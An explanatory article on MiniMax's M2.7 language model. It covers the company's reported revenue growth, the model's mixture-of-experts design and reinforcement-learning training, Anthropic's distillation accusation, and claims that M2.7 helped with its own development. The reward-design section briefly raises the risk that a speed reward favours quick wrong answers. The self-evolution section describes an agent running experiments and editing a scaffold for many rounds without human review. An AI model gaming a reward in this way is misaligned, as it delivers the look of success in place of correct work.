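# MiniMax's M2.7 model and the doubling of its recurring revenue in spring 2026

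## MiniMax and its May 2026 revenue announcement

MiniMax is a Chinese AI company based in Shanghai. It builds models that generate text, video, speech and music, and sells them through its own apps and as a service to companies and programmers who build their own software. On 18 March 2026 it released M2.7, a large language model, which is a program trained on text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. In late May the company said that its annualized recurring revenue had more than doubled in two months, and the press reported that it had reached at least $300 million.

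Annualized recurring revenue (ARR) is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a full year. The company calculates this figure itself, and it differs from recognized revenue, which a company records in its financial statements for the period in which it earned the money. Liu (2026), in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, gave the same caution about a later MiniMax figure, an ARR above $800 million in August.

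### The company

Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, was formerly a vice president of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, according to Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* (Liu, 2026) dates the company's founding to December 2021. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It raised about $619 million at HK$165 a share, at a valuation near $6.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *MiniMax eyes a Shanghai listing after a 400% run in Hong Kong*.

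Zhang reported in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing after shares surge* that the company's shares stood at HK$840 on 29 May. At that price, MiniMax was worth $33.7 billion, more than 400 times its 2025 revenue. Anyone who buys at that price is paying for future growth, so a current run rate like ARR matters more to MiniMax's shareholders than last year's accounts do.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows no revenue in 2022, $3.5 million in 2023, $30.5 million in 2024 and $79.0 million in 2025. About 73% of the 2025 total came from outside mainland China. The larger of the company's two revenue lines, "AI-native products", covers its own apps, which it sells mostly to individuals: Talkie and Xingye, for chatting with AI characters; Hailuo AI, for making videos; and MiniMax Agent, for carrying out longer tasks on a user's behalf. These apps brought in $53.1 million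 in 2025, about two thirds of the total.

The remaining $26.0 million came from what MiniMax calls "Open Platform and other AI-based enterprise services", or enterprise services for short. MiniMax sells access to its models, and customers build them into their own software. Revenue from this line grew 198% in 2025, compared with 143% for the apps. The name is a little misleading, because the line also includes individual programmers who pay for access.

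M2.7 is more likely to bring in revenue through enterprise services and MiniMax Agent than through MiniMax's other products. Talkie and Xingye run on M2-her, a separate model for conversation, and Hailuo AI depends on MiniMax's video models.

### How a language model earns money

Providers charge for access to a language model by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Customers pay for both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. MiniMax says that running M2.5, the model before M2.7, costs one dollar for an hour of continuous output at 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 tokens.

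The text travels through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request in a fixed format and receives the model's reply the same way, and the provider counts the tokens. The software can do this automatically, so a shop's customer-service system could send thousands of requests a day without its staff ever opening a MiniMax app.

Agents use tokens especially fast. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. To fix a bug, it might read the error message, open the relevant files, change a few lines, run the tests, and repeat if they fail. The model reads and writes more text at each step, so one customer with a busy agent can use more tokens than many people who ask occasional questions. MiniMax has aimed its M2 series largely at this kind of work. It released M2 and M2.1 in the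 last quarter of 2025, M2.5 in February 2026, and M2.7 in March 2026.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A company can keep them private and sell only API access, or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone can download and run within the terms of the licence. M2.7 was proprietary at launch, as VentureBeat reported, and MiniMax released the weights in April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). Customers who run a downloaded copy on their own machines buy no tokens from MiniMax, so an open model can be popular without earning its maker much.

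### What the company said in March and May

MiniMax published its 2025 results on 2 March 2026, its first since the listing. On the earnings call, management said that ARR had passed $150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*. M2.7 was not released until 18 March, so it did not contribute to that figure.

MiniMax made its next announcement on Thursday 28 May. According to Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months*, the company said that its ARR had grown by more than 100% over the previous two months. It also said that it had more than one million enterprise and developer customers worldwide, five times the number six months earlier, and about 300 million users of all kinds. The article gives no new dollar amount for ARR, only the one from February.

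Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) reported that on 29 May, the day after the announcement, MiniMax signed an agreement with the brokerage CITIC Securities to begin preparing for a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market. The company was publicizing its growth just as it began to court mainland investors. That timing is a good reason to read the wording of the figures closely, though it is not evidence against them.

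The $300 million figure comes from *MiniMax eyes China listing, takes on AI rivals like DeepSeek*, a short Bloomberg report of 30 May about MiniMax's plan to list in Shanghai. Bloomberg reported that ARR had more than doubled in two months to at least $300 million, ahead of the company's own projection, thanks to an influx of M2.7 users. It attributed these claims to Yun Yeyi, MiniMax's president, who had spoken to Bloomberg Television that week, but paraphrased her instead of quoting her.

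A video on Dailymotion, with a transcript, almost certainly shows that interview. It carries no date or broadcaster's name, but its content fits the last week of May. The interviewer asks about the permanent price cut that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just announced, and looks ahead to MiniMax's entry into a Hong Kong share index in June. Yun promises the company's next model, M3, within a few days.

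In the transcript, Yun says that ARR "more than doubled in past two months", probably beyond what the company had expected. She gives no dollar figure. She mentions M2.7 only once, to say that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) is higher than the 25% MiniMax earned overall in 2025. She discusses what drives usage in terms of better models in general.

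The company's only public support for the claim that M2.7 produced the doubling is therefore one paraphrased sentence. Yun may well have said it, perhaps off camera or in a part of the conversation that the broadcaster cut, and it would be natural for her to say. But it deserves limited weight because it is a secondhand account of an executive explaining her own company's success.

The transcript is better evidence on the revenue split. When the interviewer says that most of MiniMax's revenue comes from consumer products, Yun replies that this was last year's number and that the mix is now "almost like 50 enterprise and 50 consumers". She does not specify whether she means ARR or a recent month's revenue, and her figures are approximate and could be off by several points either way. Even so, this is a large shift from 2025, when the apps accounted for 67% of revenue.

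| | Company statement of 28 May, as Jiemian reported it | Yun's interview on Dailymotion | Bloomberg, 30 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR growth over two months | More than 100% | More than doubled | More than doubled |
| New level of ARR | None given | None given | At least $300 million |
| Reason for the growth | None given | Better models in general | Influx of M2.7 users |
| Who the one million are | Enterprise and developer customers | Enterprise customers and professional developers | Users of AI-based enterprise services |
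| Revenue split | None given | About half enterprise, half consumer | None given |

Yun sits on MiniMax's board and speaks for the company, but reports differ on her title. An AFP story on the January listing, carried by SpaceDaily, calls her co-founder and chief operating officer. By late May, Bloomberg and the television interviewer were both calling her president. The annual report lists her as an executive director. Turing Post noted that MiniMax's website named Yan as the only founder, while Yun's LinkedIn profile listed her as a co-founder.

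### Common misreadings

The $150 million ARR figure is from February, but the two months before 28 May began in late March. Neither the March call nor the May statement, as the press reported them, gave a figure for late March. If ARR was still just over $150 million then, it had barely grown for a month before it doubled. If it had already reached, say, $180 million, doubling took it to $360 million. Bloomberg's figure of "at least" $300 million is consistent with both cases. It would also be consistent with someone simply doubling the February figure to get a safe minimum. The reports support an ARR above $150 million in February and, according to Bloomberg, $300 million or more about three months later.

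Some reports also omit the word "recurring". The headline of AllMind AI's *MiniMax Revenue More Than Doubles To At Least $300 Million* presents a run rate as revenue, although the text beneath it uses the term "annualized revenue". MiniMax's recognized revenue for 2025, its latest full year, was $79.0 million.

The fivefold rise in customers took six months, while ARR doubled in two. Most reports mention the two increases together, so readers can easily assume they cover the same period. The six months began around late November 2025, before MiniMax's Hong Kong listing and well before M2.7 was released. In its annual report, MiniMax counted 214,000 enterprise customers and developers at the end of December. One million is 4.7 times that, which is roughly consistent with the fivefold figure.

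In the same passage of the annual report, MiniMax described the 214,000 as customers it had "cumulatively served", a running total that includes customers who tried the service once and left. Later reports dropped this qualification, and KrASIA described them as customers the company "now serves". If the one million figure continues the same series, it also counts everyone who has ever been a customer, and the number of active customers in May could be a good deal lower.

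The one million customers include developers as well as businesses. Jiemian's headline called them an "enterprise client base", though the article mentions developers, and Bloomberg wrote of users of enterprise services. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* kept the fuller wording, "enterprise and developer customers". The distinction matters because a company that runs its customer service on MiniMax's models and a student who spends five dollars on a weekend project each count as one customer. None of these reports gives separate figures for businesses and developers.

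*The Chinese Anthropic*, a secondhand account by TengLongAI2026 on the programmers' site DEV Community, gives figures that differ from MiniMax's. It reports 100,000 customers instead of a million and says ARR is "doubling every 60 days", although MiniMax had reported only one doubling.

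## How M2.7 is built and trained

In May 2026, two months after it released M2.7, MiniMax published a technical report on its language models, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Most of the report covers the series as a whole, and only the benchmark results and a passage on M2.7's part in its own development deal with M2.7 specifically. The architecture, attention experiments and pre-training figures are those of the original M2. MiniMax treats M2.5 and M2.7 as later versions of the same underlying network, improved by further training. The training system also predates M2.7, and MiniMax had explained much of it in *Forge* (2026), a February post about M2.5.

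There is therefore no separate recipe for M2.7, and readers cannot work out exactly what made it better than M2.5. But if the network stayed the same size, a token from M2.7 should cost MiniMax about as much to produce as one from M2.5.

### A large model that uses a small part of itself

M2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229.9 billion parameters. It uses 9.8 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token.

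The model splits its input into tokens from a vocabulary of 200,064 and turns each token into a list of 3,072 numbers. Each list then passes through 62 layers, each of which changes it in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. In M2, the feed-forward step in each layer has 256 blocks of parameters, known as experts, and each token goes through eight of them. An ordinary, "dense" model has one larger block in each layer instead, and every token goes through all of it.

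A small component called a router picks the eight. It computes a raw score for each expert, and a sigmoid function turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those from experts with higher scores. Across all 62 layers, a token passes through 496 of the model's 15,872 experts.

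Many earlier mixture-of-experts models used a softmax function instead of the sigmoid. Softmax makes the scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. If two experts both had a raw score of 2 and all the others scored very low, softmax would give each about 0.5. The sigmoid gives both 0.88, so the router can give several experts high scores at once. MiniMax also added an adjustable bias to each expert's score, which helps prevent a few experts from receiving most of the tokens.

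In a small trial, a model with more, smaller experts scored higher than one with fewer, larger experts. MiniMax trained two models on 500 billion tokens, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. One had 32 experts per layer and used two at a time, while the other had 128 and used eight. The 128-expert model scored 24.1 against 19.6 on a mathematics test and 32.5 against 29.7 on a coding test, but only 40.2 against 39.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both models used the same amount of computation, but the router could pick eight experts from 128 in about 1.4 trillion ways, compared with 496 ways to pick two from 32.

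As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, not counting the extra work of attention over long texts. M2 therefore needs roughly 20 billion operations per token, compared with 460 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

All 229.9 billion parameters have to stay loaded in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. They take up about 460 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 230 in a common compressed format that uses one byte. Operators usually spread a model of this size over several processors. MiniMax can share the fixed cost of that memory among thousands of simultaneous requests, while someone who downloads the weights for private use needs the same amount of memory to generate far fewer tokens. This probably helps MiniMax keep selling API access to a model that anyone can download.

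The running cost depends on more than the architecture. On the March earnings call, Yan Junjie said the cost of producing a million tokens with the M2 series had fallen by more than 50% between December 2025 and February 2026, according to the transcript in Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. He credited better algorithms and low-level software. That saving came before M2.7, which should also have benefited from it.

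### The return to full attention

In full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Agents therefore need a lot of computation, because their instructions, files and tool results accumulate in the text, which can reach 192,000 tokens in M2. To save memory, M2's 48 parallel sets of comparisons share eight sets of stored data about earlier tokens, which cuts that store to a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

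An earlier MiniMax model, MiniMax-Text-01, reduced computation by combining full attention with Lightning Attention, a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The combination seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale MiniMax found clear weaknesses on multi-step reasoning problems. The software for such methods was also less mature. For example, it lacked good support for prefix caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier computation when a new request begins with the same text. Agents benefit greatly from prefix caching because each step usually sends the whole history again.

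For M2, MiniMax tested sliding-window attention, in which the model compares each token only with a fixed number of the most recent ones. It trained versions that combined this with full attention in various proportions, using hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows their results before fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
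| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

RULER is a set of tests that use artificially long texts. In its common-words task (CWE, for "common words extraction"), the model must find the most frequent words in a long list, so it needs information from the whole list. At 32,000 tokens the two designs scored the same, but at 128,000 the sliding-window version was 18 points behind. It also did much worse on MTOB, which tests translation to and from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using reference material in the input. Testing only on MMLU and MATH would not have revealed these gaps.

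The results after fine-tuning were less clear. Full attention scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (54.7 to 50.2), and on a simulated telecoms help desk (32.5 to 21.0). But the sliding-window version scored higher on a retail help desk (67.5 to 62.3) and on a search test (63.0 to 58.0). Some of the gaps were also small. On GAIA-103, an assistant test with 103 questions, the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 differ by two questions. MiniMax concluded that the sliding window seriously hurt performance only beyond about 32,000 tokens, and the results before fine-tuning support that well.

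MiniMax therefore accepted using more compute on long inputs in return for better results, a reasonable choice for a company that wants to sell to people who run agents. MiniMax says in the report that it expects forms of attention that use less compute to become more relevant as inputs grow longer, and that it is investing in the data and software they would need.

### Writing several tokens in one pass

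A language model normally runs its whole network once for every token it generates. M2 has three small extra modules that predict the next few tokens, a technique called multi-token prediction. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single pass.

Suppose the model has written "The tests", and the modules draft "pass", "on" and "Linux". In one pass, the main model computes the word it would have written at each position. If its words match "pass" and "on" but its third word is "macOS", it keeps the first two drafted words and adds "macOS", so the pass produces three words instead of one. If all three drafted words match, the pass produces four, and if the first doesn't match, it still produces one. The quality of the text does not suffer, because the main model checks every drafted word before it reaches the user.

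Checking four tokens together is faster than generating them one at a time, largely because the processor does not have to fetch the same parameters from memory for each token. MiniMax gives no figure for the overall speedup, which depends on how often the guesses are right. Routine code should benefit more than unusual prose because it is easier to predict.

MiniMax trained the original M2 with one such module and later expanded to three, copying parameters from the main model to initialize the new ones. It kept training the modules during reinforcement learning because, as the main model's outputs changed, modules left unchanged would have made more wrong predictions.

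Training a model to predict further ahead may improve the model itself. In the small trial, which used a model with 17.8 billion parameters, adding the module raised the mathematics score from 19.6 to 21.3. MiniMax calls the improvement consistent across benchmarks, though the MMLU score fell from 39.8 to 39.7 and two of the gains were under half a point.

### Turning real software work into training tasks

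MiniMax trained the base model on 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic writing, books, code and other material, with extra weight on code, mathematics and science. During pre-training, it gradually raised the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 192,000. A model that has only learned to predict text is not yet good at using tools to work through a task, so it needs tasks to practise on and a reliable way to tell success from failure.

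MiniMax took many of its software tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A pull request on GitHub is a proposed change to a project, usually with a description of the problem and often with tests that show whether the change works. MiniMax collected accepted pull requests from public, permissively licensed code and kept those with relevant tests.

Each task also needs a working copy of the project. An AI agent writes the instructions for building one inside a container, an isolated environment with the right software installed. If the build fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. Building is harder in languages such as Java, Rust and C++, where compiler versions and other components have to match.

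When the model fixes a bug, its reward comes from the tests. For example, a calendar program might crash on 29 February. The pull request that fixes it would contain a test for that date, which fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Other tests, for ordinary dates, pass before and after the change. MiniMax first confirms that the human programmer's solution passes all the tests. It then gives the old code to the model and runs the same tests on the model's solution. The February test checks whether the model fixed the bug, and the others check whether it broke something else.

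Other kinds of work need different checks. For a new feature, MiniMax uses the tests the programmer added with it. For a change meant to make a program faster, it looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in performance. A separate model checks that each task's description matches its tests and fills in missing information, since the tests may otherwise require something the description omits.

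MiniMax also makes several tasks out of one pull request. It can add more bugs, combine neighbouring changes into a longer repair, or ask the model to write a test that exposes the bug rather than fix it. The data includes code-review tasks, in which a second language model judges the answer. Their reward is less reliable, and MiniMax calls them only "approximately verifiable". In all, the data covers more than ten programming languages.

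To create command-line tasks, MiniMax rewrites suitable questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It removes hints such as file paths and favours versions that a reference model often fails.

A complete application built from scratch is harder to grade, because there is no existing project with tests and users care how the result looks as well as whether it works. MiniMax had experienced engineers write task templates and grading criteria, and it uses another agent to try out what the model builds. This verifier first checks that the program installs, starts and loads without errors, and rejects it immediately if not. It then clicks buttons, fills in forms and follows the main functions from beginning to end in a real browser. Finally, it judges layout, colours and other visual qualities. It must record a pass or fail for every criterion, with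 evidence.

MiniMax uses the overall pass rate to decide which of the model's attempts to keep as training examples. Running the application is a better test than asking a model to read the code, because code can look correct and still crash. The visual judgement is weaker evidence, since it depends on the verifier's taste and on how well the engineers wrote the criteria. For example, the engineers noticed that early models overused template-like gradient backgrounds and wrote instructions against them. MiniMax then left out part of those instructions during training so that the model would learn to follow them without having to read them each time.

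MiniMax used these methods for the whole series, but according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, it added new types of task for M2.5 and M2.7, including deep web research and machine-learning engineering. The paper also attributes M2.7's better score at building a project from a written description to new data on complete software projects.

### Learning from its own attempts

MiniMax first trained the model on worked examples that alternate between reasoning and using tools. After each step, M2 keeps its earlier reasoning in the text it works from. Removing that reasoning worsened results in MiniMax's tests, especially on long research and software tasks. Keeping it also gives an agent more text to process at every step.

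Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software scores each attempt. The software then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above a baseline and lowers it for tokens in attempts that scored below.

One difficulty is that an agent's attempt can take hours. By the time it reaches training, the model may have changed, and the probabilities with which it would write the same tokens have changed too. MiniMax deals with this through an algorithm called CISPO, short for Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization. Each token contributes the following amount to the quantity that training tries to increase:

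**clipped ratio × advantage × log(current probability of the token)**

The ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The advantage is the reward from that token onward minus the baseline. CISPO averages these contributions over all tokens in all attempts at a task, so every token counts equally, whether the attempt was long or short.

Suppose an agent wrote a command beginning with the token "grep" when that token had a probability of 0.20. The model has since changed, and the probability is now 0.30, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. CISPO caps this ratio at a fixed limit. MiniMax does not give the limit in its report, so this example uses 1.2, which reduces the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. If the reward from this point on was 1.0 and the baseline was 0.4, the advantage is 0.6, and the token's contribution is 1.2 × 0.6 × log(0.30), or 0.72 ×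 log(0.30).

Training treats the 0.72 as a constant, so it can increase the contribution only by making "grep" more likely. Raising the token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31 would add about 0.024. Without the cap, the factor would be 0.9 and the same change would add about 0.030. The cap therefore limits how strongly any one token can affect the model. If the attempt had gone badly, with an advantage of −0.4, the factor would be −0.48 and training would make "grep" less likely.

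PPO, an older and widely used method, also limits the ratio. With the same limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, "grep" would have no effect on a PPO update because its ratio is already past the limit, whereas CISPO keeps the token and caps its weight. MiniMax also sets a lower bound of zero, but this has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. If the probability of "grep" had fallen from 0.20 to 0.02, the ratio would be 0.1 and the token would count for very little.

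The reward has three parts:

**reward = α × process + β × speed + performance**

Performance measures success at the task, for example by running the tests on a bug fix. The process part scores the agent's behaviour along the way, penalizing mixed languages or tool calls in the wrong format and rewarding well-structured reasoning. An attempt may involve thousands of actions, and a single score at the end would give little indication of which ones helped. The weights α and β set how much process and speed count relative to performance. MiniMax does not publish their values.

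The speed part of the reward depends on the ratio of the attempt's duration to a reference time. Suppose an agent has to read three files, and each takes ten seconds. Reading them one after another takes 30 seconds, but requesting them together takes about ten. With a reference time of 20 seconds, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the faster attempt gets a higher reward. This could teach a model to hurry, so the performance part has to be weighted heavily enough that quick wrong answers aren't favored. MiniMax argues that large differences in duration between equally correct attempts justify the speed reward, but it reports no comparison of training with and without it.

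MiniMax trained the model on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together, because training on one kind after another had tended to damage what the model had learned earlier. Early stages gave more weight to reasoning and general tasks, and later stages to coding and agent tasks.

### Forge, the training system

The software that runs this process is called Forge. Its main advantage is that MiniMax can train the model inside many different scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. A scaffold sends its requests to a gateway in Forge, much as a customer's software would send them to an API. Forge records what the model received and wrote, regardless of how the scaffold works internally.

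Many of MiniMax's customers have their own scaffolds, and MiniMax found that a model's performance often varied greatly between them. It therefore connected hundreds of types of scaffold, with thousands of tool-calling formats, for training. A model that works well only in its developer's own software would be hard to sell through an API, so this part of the training may matter as much to revenue as a higher benchmark score.

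Attempts take anywhere from seconds to hours, so it is hard to decide when to train on each one. If the system trained on them strictly in order, one slow attempt would hold up all the others. If it took whichever finished first, it would train on short, easy tasks first and hard ones later, which could make training unstable. MiniMax uses a compromise it calls windowed first-in-first-out scheduling.

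In a queue of ten attempts, a window of three matches the proportion of 0.3 that MiniMax uses. Suppose attempts 2 and 3 finish within seconds, while attempt 1 needs three hours. The system can train on 2 and 3 immediately, then must wait for attempt 1, even if attempts 4 to 10 are ready. After it trains on attempt 1, the window moves to attempts 4, 5 and 6. Some processors still sit idle, but the hard tasks stay mixed with the easy ones.

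Forge also avoids a lot of repeated computation. Each step of an agent's work becomes a separate training example that contains the whole history up to that point. If an agent takes 80 steps of equal length, the examples grow from one unit to 80 and total 3,240 units, most of which is repeated text. Prefix-tree merging combines the examples into a tree so that the system processes each shared beginning only once. That leaves 80 units, about one fortieth as much. The result is the same because later text does not affect how the model processes earlier text.

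MiniMax reports that this method speeds up training by up to 40 times. Its February post left out the "up to", but the more cautious wording is better because the gain depends on how much text the examples share. Examples from agents that delete or summarize their history share less.

The figure also applies only to the step that updates the model. Producing the attempts is a separate step that takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If the updates took 40% of the total, for example, making them 40 times faster would shorten the whole process by 39%.

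### The teacher models and Anthropic's accusation

Some of M2's training examples came from other models. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and developers often use it legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. MiniMax writes in the report that it distilled examples from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which it does not name. The phrase appears in the part on office work and research, which covers web searches, documents, spreadsheets and slides. MiniMax does not mention teacher models in the part on coding data.

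Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had accused MiniMax of improper distillation three months earlier. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), dated 23 February, that MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said this violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not offer Claude commercially in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and said they targeted agentic coding and tool use.

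Anthropic said it had identified MiniMax from request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and had checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It said it noticed the activity while it was still going on, and that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific, and Anthropic is the company best placed to see the traffic, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with MiniMax and used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

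The post does not name the MiniMax model. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to follow the process through to the model's launch, which implies that the model was already out by 23 February. M2.7 appeared on 18 March, so an earlier model is more likely. M2.7 belongs to the same series and could have inherited something from such training, but neither company's account establishes that. MiniMax's phrase about teacher models doesn't establish it either, because it could refer to many different models, including MiniMax's own. The phrase also appears in connection with office and research tasks, while Anthropic's accusation concerns coding and tools.

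MiniMax does not seem to have answered in the days after the accusation. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Babu reported in the Reuters story *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed had found no public response from any of the three developers when it published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Dolphin Research's *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026), a condensed transcript of the earnings call on 2 March, does not mention the subject either, but it may omit parts of the call.

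China's commerce ministry responded to a later accusation against Moonshot over a model released in July. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry was not responding on MiniMax's behalf.

It is unclear how much difference the exchanges could have made. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot. At that length, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 130 to 325 billion tokens. That is about 1% or less of M2's pre-training data, but a lot for fine-tuning. The set of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open American model, had about 20 billion tokens.

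Even so, Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to the abilities of Chinese models. Training on good output from one model sometimes makes another worse, and reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts. The last point fits CISPO, which compares the model's current probabilities with those it had when it wrote each token. An outside model could still help indirectly. Anthropic pointed out that developers can use a stronger model to produce the reinforcement learning tasks, which the new model then attempts by itself.

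## How much of its own development M2.7 did

*Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, the post that launched M2.7, calls it MiniMax's first model "deeply participating in its own evolution" (MiniMax, 2026). The phrase covers three pieces of work: an early internal version of M2.7 helped staff run training experiments, M2.7 rewrote the software around a coding model, and it entered 22 machine-learning competitions. Only the training experiments relate directly to M2.7's own weights, and the main evidence for the model's part in them is a percentage that MiniMax does not explain.

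### Help with the training experiments

MiniMax's reinforcement learning team uses the model as an agent in its daily work. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which looks up earlier research, prepares the data and starts the experiment. It watches the measurements as the experiment runs. If something looks wrong, it reads the logs, looks for the cause and changes the code or settings. It also runs smoke tests, which are quick checks that the changed software works at all.

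If the average reward dropped sharply overnight, for example, the agent might find that a test machine had run out of disk space, so that correct solutions counted as failures. It could clear the disk and restart the run, which would otherwise produce useless data until someone arrived in the morning.

People still set the goals and make the major decisions. Between their reviews, the agent can continue on its own only with analysis of limited scope, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The agent works inside a scaffold with lasting memory, safety limits, evaluation tools and "skills" (stored instructions for particular jobs). MiniMax says an internal version of M2.7 wrote all of the scaffold's code.

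MiniMax puts M2.7's share of the work at 30% to 50%, but it has described that work in different ways. According to the launch post, M2.7 "is capable of handling" that much of the reinforcement learning team's workflow. According to the technical report, it takes on that much of the "daily iteration workload". CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) cites a company statement that limits the figure to certain research and development scenarios. VentureBeat dropped these limits and wrote that M2.7 had handled 30% to 50% of "its own development workflow". That would include designing the network, collecting data and deciding what to train, and MiniMax did not claim that much.

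Neither the post nor the technical report explains how MiniMax measured the share. It could be a share of steps, working hours or code changes, or an estimate by the team, and these can differ widely. If the agent does five of an experiment's ten steps, its share of the steps is 50%. But if those five steps used to take two hours out of ten, its share of the working time is 20%. The range might reflect differences between experiments, or just uncertainty.

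Even an accurate figure for M2.7's share of the work would not show how much faster MiniMax developed the model. If an experiment needs ten hours of staff time followed by 40 hours of computation, an agent that does four hours of the staff's work almost instantly shortens the cycle from 50 hours to 46, or by 8%. The saving would be larger if the agent also caught failed runs early.

M2.7 can't have helped with its own development from the beginning, because MiniMax first needed a working internal version. MiniMax released M2.7 only about a month after M2.5, so the model had little time to influence its own training. Some of the benefit probably went to later models, since MiniMax describes the scaffold as driving the cycle that produces the next generation.

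M2.7 was also "first" only to a degree. When MiniMax released M2.5 in February, it said the model was already completing 30% of all the company's tasks, from research to sales and finance, and generating 80% of its newly committed code. It didn't explain how it arrived at those figures either.

In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka points out that the 30% to 50% figure is an internal measurement with too little detail for anyone to reproduce. He treats it as an example of how MiniMax uses the model in its own work, which seems right. Agents in early 2026 could plausibly do this kind of monitoring and debugging, so there is little reason to doubt that M2.7 was useful, but the percentage carries little information.

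Other laboratories have also reported that AI helps develop their models, but such claims depend on what counts as help. OpenAI had already said that early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex helped find bugs during that model's training, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more systematic measure. Claude models investigated about 15,000 research and development tasks sampled from internal records and rated how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work entirely alone. The ratings are hardly independent, since Anthropic's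 own models made them, but Anthropic did explain what they counted. MiniMax's figure has no such threshold and covers one team's routine, so it does not show that MiniMax was ahead of Anthropic in March. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in his laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

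### A hundred rounds on a coding scaffold

In a separate experiment, MiniMax asked M2.7 to improve a model's programming performance by changing the scaffold around it. M2.7 worked for more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round it analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code and reran the tests. It then compared the results with earlier ones and kept or reversed the change. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

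Some of the gain came from better sampling settings, which control how a model chooses among possible next tokens. One of these is temperature, T, which affects the probabilities as follows:

**probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens**

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 88% and 12%, so the model picks the less likely token less often. That can prevent careless errors, but it can also make an agent repeat a failed approach.

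M2.7 also searched for the best frequency and presence penalties, which both discourage repetition. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score further each time the token appears, while a presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount once the token has appeared. But code may have to repeat a variable's name dozens of times, and too strong a penalty could make the model write the wrong name.

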